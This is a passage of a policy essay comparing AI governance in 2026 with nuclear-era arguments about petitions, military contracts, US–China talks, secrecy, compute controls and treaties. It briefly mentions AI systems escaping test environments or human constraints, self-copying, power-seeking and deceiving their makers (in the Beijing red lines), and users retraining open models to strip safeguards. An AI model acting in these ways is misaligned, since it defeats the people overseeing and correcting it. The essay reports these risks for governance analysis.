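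The organisers of the July 2026 meeting in Rome appealed directly to the nuclear past. Pugwash helped organise it, and Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says the participants included AI industry representatives and "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI". They met at the Vatican for two days and signed a declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* counts more than 200 participants. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) says that more than 30 laureates gathered in Rome, and *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed that day.

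In the preamble printed in *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the participants wrote that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and added, "We failed". Their most concrete request, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), was a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. This is much narrower than a ban on superintelligence and easier to defend to a patriotic official, since no country gains from a machine starting a nuclear war by mistake.

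### The staff petition of July 2026

Two weeks later, employees of the companies themselves published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They explained that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

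The count rose quickly. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 are anonymous. The next day Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200. A tally reprinted by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

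| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable count of employees and many of them are not researchers. The shares are far below that of the Met Lab scientists who signed Szilard's petition. But the signers of the AI text included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Signing was hardly a protest, since much of the management agreed with the text. In June OpenAI's leaders had already called for an international body able to slow development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

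The signers gave different reasons, even within OpenAI. Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Micah Carroll feared that no nation would win an international race. Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The text was mild enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, objected that the text was too mild and hid the real danger behind phrases like "emerging risks". His criticism of the wording was fair, but a blunter text would probably have lost the senior signers who made officials notice it.

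The petition's effect is hard to show. Amodei's September essay borrowed its title and linked to it, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his plan. Karpf also asks why companies racing for market share should set the pace. The plan may also have been a response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and posted warnings that AI was advancing dangerously fast. Shultz (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei published four days after those posts spread online. Coxon could tell the public why he was leaving, whereas Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos under a cover story.

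In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter gave few details. This lack of detail made it less persuasive, but people bound by such agreements could hardly have given much more.

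### Refusing military work

The largest early protest by AI staff concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. By April 2018 about 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter saying that the company should not be "in the business of war". They asked it to cancel its contract and promise never to build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

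The staff won most of what they wanted from Google, but other companies took over the work and Maven grew. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis and a colleague explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Google's new principles did not oblige him to break his 2018 pledge, but the company was now using the argument that democracies should lead to justify dropping a limit its own staff had demanded.

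A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models in classified work, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI made its own deal within hours, and Fortune (2026) reported that it seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

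Both men appealed to national loyalty. Anthropic wanted to supply the American armed forces and had done so. Its first condition protected only Americans, because it believed that spying on them would betray the country's values. Altman's reply resembles Teller's answer to Szilard, that building a weapon gives nobody a special say in its use. It has the same weakness, because classified contracts keep voters from knowing what their government is doing. Only Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons also protected people in other countries.

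Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side in a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged Google and OpenAI to refuse to allow their models to be used for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". News reports give very different totals, mainly because people kept signing:

- nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, in an early report by The Decoder;
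- more than 200 on 27 February, in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026);
- over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*;
- nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune;
- nearly a thousand, in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's two limits. Some Google and OpenAI staff also filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, which was unusual because a victory would help their employers' competitor. But the letter did not stop OpenAI from making its deal, and by April Google was reportedly close to a deal of its own for classified work with its Gemini models.

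More than 560 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, more than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. In the letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), the signers warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Their best argument was that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so harmful uses could happen without the employees' knowledge. A contract might forbid such uses, but Google could not check whether the government was complying. This is a good reason to distrust a written limit, but a weaker reason to refuse every classified task, including harmless ones such as translation or logistics.

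Letters show how many people feel strongly, but surveys are a better guide to what most researchers think. The survey evidence on military work is old, though. A 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations more than national militaries, and had little trust in Chinese technology companies. If those opinions still hold, most researchers would probably support Anthropic's limits rather than a complete refusal of military work. But the survey predates the war in Ukraine, ChatGPT and most of the rivalry with China, and many people in today's workforce were still students at the time.

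### Unofficial dialogue with Chinese scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing AI has to the early Pugwash conferences. Senior scientists from China and Western countries first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and had met again in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai by July 2025. Regular participants have included the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who chairs a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance, has also taken part, which gives the group some of the official access Szilard wanted.

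In Beijing in March 2024, the participants recalled that scientific and government coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

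The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 had the more modest purpose of setting research priorities. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April and agreed to prioritize research on how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and control them once they are running. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others. They did not have to settle who should lead in AI, because a company or country can share a method for testing whether a model is deceptive without revealing how to build a better model. Work on safety is not always easy to separate from work on capability, since a technique that makes a system more reliable also makes it more useful.

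An effect on governments is much harder to find. Some of the Beijing limits resemble proposals in the 2025 call for red lines, but Bengio and others supported both, so the resemblance mainly shows that they were consistent. A better candidate is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI for years by then. R. David Edelman, interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva*, has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. But the American government had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, so at most the talks helped persuade Beijing to say it too. No letters have come to light like those between Kennedy and Khrushchev about the black boxes.

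### Researchers in China

Some Chinese scientists have warned about AI as plainly as their Western counterparts. Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton and Bengio on managing extreme AI risks. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company best known abroad, said at a conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but expected its effect on society to be negative.

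Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, predicted in a blog post of 13 September 2026 that AI would match his own work within a year (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He kept going because he thought slowing down would achieve nothing, since other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also believed that the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and he did not trust American companies to make it so. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be no less serious than "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

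Zhang rightly calls that comparison abhorrent. It is also the argument of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum with the sides reversed. Amodei fears what an autocratic Chinese state would do with superior AI, Liu fears the same of an American company, and both give that fear as a reason to keep building. Readers in China mostly supported Liu. Zhang writes that Chinese technologists grew up in "an internationalist milieu," thought they shared an outlook with their American counterparts, and were furious to learn that some Americans see a new Cold War.

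Liu was freer to criticise Anthropic than his own government. He broke off a sentence about communism because he feared the censors would not pass it. By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, and a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically. His post may be sincere, but Chinese researchers cannot publish the opposite opinion as safely, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what they all think.

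The Chinese state also limits AI researchers' contact with colleagues abroad. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. A 2017 law requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. The law is not evidence that the state has asked any particular scientist for help, although foreigners often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese scientists.

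Chinese academics have grounds for distrust too. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that on 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his plan for a democratic coalition, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. A Chinese scientist could reasonably conclude that Washington could withdraw access to American AI at will, as it could with atomic research after the McMahon Act.

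In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Zeng and Yao had been saying similar things for years, and they may have influenced the essay, since scientists of their standing advise the government. But Chinese officials had also watched a year of alarming incidents at American companies, and the journal's editors have their own reasons to stress dangers that foreign companies created. The essay makes it safer for other Chinese researchers to talk about losing control of AI.

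### Migration and divided allegiance

AI research in the United States depends on immigrants, as the Manhattan Project did. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Most who come seem to stay. The refugee physicists had a compelling reason to support the country that took them in, because the regime they had fled was its enemy. Many Chinese researchers in America, by contrast, have parents in China, expect to visit them and feel no hostility to either country.

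The American government has sometimes treated such ties as suspicious in themselves. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics over undisclosed links to China. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Officials had good reason to look for theft, but a grant application is poor evidence of espionage, as was Bohr's friendship with Kapitza in 1944.

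Company policy can also force a choice. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, citing the company's statements about China as a large part of the reason. Anthropic had just barred companies under Chinese control from using its products and described China as an adversarial nation. Yao added that most of his colleagues probably disagreed with that description. Anthropic lost a researcher, but the United States did not, because he moved to another American company. A company that tells its staff they are in a contest between nations should expect some of them to feel that it places them on the opposing side.

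### Stolen secrets and open models

The clearest criminal case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. At the time, he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. His lawyers argued that the files were not really secret because so many Google employees could open them.

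Ding's motives seem to have had little in common with those of the nuclear spies. Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May gave secrets to a government and did not do it mainly for money, whereas Ding stood to gain a business. He wrote in an application to a Shanghai talent programme that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but this is weak evidence of patriotism because he was asking for official support. Nobody has shown that he claimed to be acting for humanity. Not every accusation of AI theft involves a foreign state. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets before moving to OpenAI.

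The people who still make Hall's argument about monopoly mostly break no law. Liu gave a version of it as his reason for staying at DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Unlike Hall, DeepSeek does not have to pick one government to trust, and other people can inspect and criticise the models it releases.

Open release still favours some people over others. DeepSeek gains users and reputation from it, and China gains influence where its models become the standard. American companies also benefit, since many build on Chinese models. A company that publishes a model cannot choose who uses it. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described adapting an early open model from Meta, which had not approved the use.

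A company also cannot take a model back once people have copied it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The benefits of wide access probably outweigh this risk for models that are only modestly useful to an attacker. But publishing the parameters of a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon would be closer to publishing a bomb design than to publishing the discovery of fission, and Liu's fear of monopoly would not justify it.

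## Which nuclear-era arguments hold for AI

Liu Shengyu's fear of an American monopoly and Dario Amodei's case for a democratic lead both have close nuclear precedents. The older arguments depended on facts about the bomb, such as how hard it was to copy and how easily other countries could detect a test. Where those facts differ for AI, an argument can be stronger or weaker than it was in 1945, and one that was right then can be wrong now.

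### How AI differs from the bomb

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences between early nuclear technology and AI. Events have overtaken several items on the list.

| Difference | Zaidi and Dafoe in 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Companies, whatever governments do | Still companies, but Washington has restricted finished models |
| Secrecy | AI is more public and more widely held | Leading American companies keep their models' parameters secret; several Chinese ones publish theirs |
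| Barriers to entry | Lower for AI | Low for using a model, very high for training one at the frontier |
| Seeing the danger | AI's accident risks are subtle or seem fantastic | Real incidents have made some of them concrete, without a Hiroshima |
| Safety | Harder for AI, a complex adaptive system | Unchanged |
| Verification | Easier for nuclear weapons | Unchanged |
| Strategic value | Levels off for nuclear weapons, with no obvious plateau for AI | Unchanged |
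| Great powers | Less opposed than in 1946 | More hostile than in 2021, though their leaders met three times in 2026 |

Strategic value may be the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after suffering a surprise attack, extra warheads add little, so two rivals can both feel fairly safe with unequal stockpiles. Nobody has identified a comparable point for AI, and a more capable system might always bring a further advantage.

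Zaidi and Dafoe advise paying more attention to how people in the 1940s reasoned and misjudged one another than to the failure of international control, because one large shock could have changed that outcome.

Other critics think the comparison does harm. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that the head of a frontier AI company can make a decision of great consequence nearly alone by releasing a model, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But a launch kills directly and within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it. She quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world. This is a serious problem for officials who talk of a new Manhattan Project, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in February 2025, because they picture a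 government that builds something and keeps it, and overlook a company's release of it to the public.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort people take from comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, he points out that people speak much less of Hiroshima than of the Manhattan Project, and that they know the nuclear story has not ended in catastrophe. He thinks the real difference lies in political economy. Nobody's savings depended on the bomb, and a colleague he cites observed that winding down the project would not have crashed the stock market. In a *Financial Times* column, published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026), he adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. By that reasoning, people who fear extinction from AI should compare their position with the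 1949 hydrogen bomb debate.

Tooze is right about the money, but he flatters the physicists when he contrasts today's businessmen with "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". Rotblat, who knew the bombmakers, thought most of them had no moral scruples about the work.

### Who decides in 2026

Until 2026 the American government had rarely tried to stop an AI company from offering a model. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign users from two of Anthropic's models. An executive order issued the same month had asked companies only for voluntary early access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in *Lawfare*, reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July and that OpenAI limited the first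 release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

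These measures weaken Gibbons's comparison between company heads and presidents, since a company head in the United States can no longer count on releasing a model without official objection. They give the government much less power than the McMahon Act did. The June order controlled who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, and the accord depends on the companies' consent. Researchers who want restraint therefore have to persuade their employer to limit what it builds and, increasingly, persuade the government to limit what the company releases. The government may also intervene for reasons these researchers dislike, such as protecting a national lead through export controls. Restricting foreigners' access to a model does not necessarily make the model safer.

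### A rival will build it anyway

In 1940 Frisch and Peierls could only infer that Germans were probably working on a bomb, and Belfield's warning about races is based on how wrong that inference had become by 1942. For AI, a rival certainly exists, so the factual premise is much stronger than it was for the bomb. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and test how close it comes to the best American models.

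In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists gave for continuing to work on it, and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. He concludes that someone is extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is technically possible. He may be right, but that would not justify any particular person in helping to build it.

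The usual objection is that the people who describe the race profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American account of the race to a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and full of industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned of China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. These industry ties are a reason to check the claim, but Kimi, a Chinese model, is evidence of a race regardless of who profits from describing one.

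A better objection is that "a rival will build it anyway" assumes the leader's pace doesn't affect the rival's, which is doubtful. Competitors can learn from a released model what is possible, and they can use its answers to train their own. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much. The argument still holds against one company or country stopping alone for long, because a rival a few months behind would soon pass it. It doesn't hold against slowing down together, which may even be easier when the two sides are close, since neither can expect an easy win. Nor does it justify speeding up, if the rival soon gains much of the extra speed too.

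### Secrecy buys only a short lead

Franck's committee expected secrecy to protect the United States for only a few years, because the physics was already in print. Officials who disagreed tended to underrate the Soviet Union. As late as 1948, Groves described Soviet industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Censorship could also reveal secrets. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned an unforeseen poisoning of the Hanford reactors, a build-up of neutron-absorbing material. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two could see what he wanted to hide.

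The lead in AI is far shorter. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of test results. On 3 December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The Soviet test came 1,484 days after Hiroshima. Suppose that the leader has a lead of *L* days and discloses something that saves its rival *s* days. The remaining lead is

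max(*L* − *s*, 0).

The same disclosure then has very different effects.

| | Atomic bomb | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1,484 days | 93 days |
| Left after a disclosure that saves the rival 60 days | 1,424 days (4% lost) | 33 days (65% lost) |
| Left after a disclosure that saves the rival a year | 1,119 days (25% lost) | None |

Acheson's committee thought the Soviet Union might gain at most a year from the theory disclosed during the 1946 talks. The United States would still have been three years ahead, whereas a much smaller disclosure would erase most of an AI company's lead. This helps explain why AI companies guard their methods so closely. But the last column can also support the opposite conclusion. A company can lose at most 93 days by revealing details of a model it has already released, because the rival would catch up by then anyway. A government that wants to use its lead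 to make AI safe, as Aschenbrenner proposed, has about three months to do so.

The comparison has several limits:

- The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. On that day the lag was 64 days, which is the closer equivalent of the Soviet figure.
- Raschka counted only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best Chinese model may also not be an open one.
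- Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. An analysis posted on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for.
- Before August 1949 the Soviet Union had no bomb at all, while Kimi can already do most of what its rivals can.
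- A lead in quantity can outlast a lead in design. The United States had well over a hundred bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and a country with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model.

Even a ten-month lag would be less than a quarter of the American nuclear lead, so the argument that secrecy gains little time is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. The best objection is that AI may soon speed up research. If research became ten times faster, 93 days would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, and a company might gain a decisive advantage before anyone caught up. A few weeks of secrecy could then matter a great deal. Protecting a model's parameters from theft is also worthwhile because criminals might misuse them, however close the race is.

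### Rivals should be told early

Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before either side had settled its policy. He reasoned that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help, so saying nothing to Stalin would damage trust and protect little. Chinese companies can build advanced AI without American help, so this part of his argument applies to AI. They also need to be told less than Stalin did, because they can read the published papers and use the products. But they cannot easily learn what has gone wrong inside American companies or how those companies test for such problems.

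The two governments began to discuss this in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met again in Washington on 24 September, they added a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for technical talks, according to SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). Trade officials and company heads played a larger part in these meetings than in Biden's summits with Xi, which diplomats dominated.

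Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

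Trump and Xi met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety rules for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On paper this goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a system once.

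Early warning is probably the nuclear-era proposal that suits AI best. A rival that receives an alert that a model has escaped its test environment learns something about the model's abilities, but the rival is so close behind that it will soon have similar models and perhaps the same problem. The warning then protects people in both countries, and the sender loses little by giving it. Bohr's argument gives much less support to sharing the methods that make a model more capable.

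The main objection is that neither government can tell what the other has left out, so a country that reports its accidents honestly may only embarrass itself while its rival keeps quiet. The approach also comes later than Bohr would have wanted. Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved. A modest warning system can survive such disputes, but the general trust Bohr hoped for is much less likely to.

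### An international authority can control the dangerous inputs

The consultants of 1946 relied on the scarcity of uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A handful of companies design them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. An authority monitoring chips would have far fewer places to watch than one monitoring the world's uranium deposits.

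Frontier training is also hard to hide. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which could fit in a car, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

Chips are harder to control than uranium in other ways. Uranium turned out to be less scarce than the consultants thought, and chips could become less scarce too. They are scarce because they are difficult to make, and export controls give China a strong reason to learn how. Most chips also do ordinary work, so limiting them would burden businesses and users far more than limiting uranium did in 1946. Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing, while the critical mass of uranium never changes. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, an authority would have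 to make its limit eight times tighter after three years to keep that ability out of reach.

Fermi and Rabi's pledge needed no inspectors because other countries could detect a bomb test from abroad. A training run gives off no comparable signal. Satellite images can show a data centre and help estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company can also use the finished model internally without telling anyone.

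It isn't even clear which computing to count. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot built the model on the same base as its predecessor and improved it mainly through further training. An authority that watched only for very large initial training runs could have missed the new model.

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for the largest data centres, provided that inspectors can go inside or the chips keep reliable records. An authority could probably supervise the most expensive training for some years, but its control would weaken as methods improved. The argument fails for older or smaller models that can still help criminals.

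### A Baruch Plan for AI

A literal Baruch Plan for AI would have an international authority own the largest data centres and do the most advanced training. Current proposals tend to borrow other parts of the nuclear record. The draft treaty of November 2025 combines a ban on superintelligence with inspection, an arrangement that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants considered and rejected. Other proposals call for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants owned by governments or companies. In September 2026 American lawmakers proposed a national law that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would not bind China, so its sponsors face the objection that Strauss raised against giving up the hydrogen bomb alone.

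The most elaborate plan comes from the forecasting group AI Futures. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could wreck the other's AI hardware. The plan combines the openness Bohr proposed with the deterrence he meant openness to make unnecessary. It addresses bad faith, because a country that cheated would risk losing its hardware. But it would also leave computing that much of the economy depends on permanently open to attack, and a false alarm could do great damage.

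Some obstacles to a treaty are smaller than in 1946. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, which by Zaidi and Dafoe's reasoning should make a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Neither side would have to open its territory while the other kept the only weapons. But the United States has more and better chips, so a freeze would still favour it.

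Other obstacles have grown. The United States could have dismantled its handful of bombs in 1946, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The conflict between transparency and security has also changed. Stalin feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers, a concern that applies less to large data centres because they are already visible. But an inspector with deep access to an AI company's computers might be able to leave with a copy of the model, whereas no inspector could take away a uranium plant.

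Leaders' support is also doubtful. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global regulation on the same day that he and Xi discussed guardrails. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that broad support for radical plans "can be tenuous and cynical", as it was in Washington in 1946. There is reason to suspect the same of companies that endorse an international body while racing to build the next model.

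An authority that owns frontier AI therefore has very poor prospects. The prospects are better for a narrower agreement to count advanced chips, audit the largest training projects and report serious incidents. The 1946 consultants would reasonably object that inspection without ownership leaves the rivalry in place. But a limited agreement might still slow the most dangerous work, and it would give both governments some practice before they needed a stronger one.

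### Builders have a special duty to speak

Franck's committee claimed a duty to speak because its members knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard of. AI researchers can no longer say this about AI in general, since the public has heard the warnings for years, but they can still say it about particular facts, such as what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved in tests and how much of a company's research is now done by AI.

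The opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a deep moral and political responsibility. The nuclear record supports the claim about responsibility better than the claim about influence, since the Chicago scientists probably changed nothing about the use of the bomb. AI researchers have more bargaining power because rival companies compete to hire them and because they can speak while the public is still debating what to do.

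Tooze raises the most serious objection. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, many people immediately suspected them of spreading alarm to get rules that would protect their own position. Franck had no commercial interest in his warnings. A chief executive's warning can be sincere and still help the company, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is sincere.

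The duty to warn therefore holds, but it is mainly a duty to give evidence. A researcher who reports a failed safety test gives an auditor something to check, whatever the researcher's motives. Saying that AI could end humanity takes no inside knowledge, so builders who say it deserve a hearing but no special deference. Company heads have a duty to do more than warn, because they can postpone a release themselves, whereas Szilard could only petition the president. Their warnings are also hard to take at face value if they keep doing what they warn about.

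### Ending a monopoly makes the world safer

Hall's argument depended on deterrence. If two states can each destroy the other, each knows whom to punish for an attack, and neither dares to launch one. Whether deterrence kept the peace is still disputed, but it was at least a reason to think two nuclear powers might be safer than one.

The argument against a monopoly applies poorly to AI. No company or country has a monopoly on advanced models now, so the argument concerns one that might arise if AI research sped up sharply. A second state with comparable systems could then prevent the first from dominating everyone. But AI's strategic value isn't known to level off, so the two might never reach a stable balance, and each would keep fearing that the other was about to pull ahead. Open release also gives the model to many others besides a second state, including people whom nobody can deter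 because nobody knows who they are.

Moonshot evidently saw some of this danger. Maier describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the parameters. This was responsible, though users may be able to restore the ability by retraining the model.

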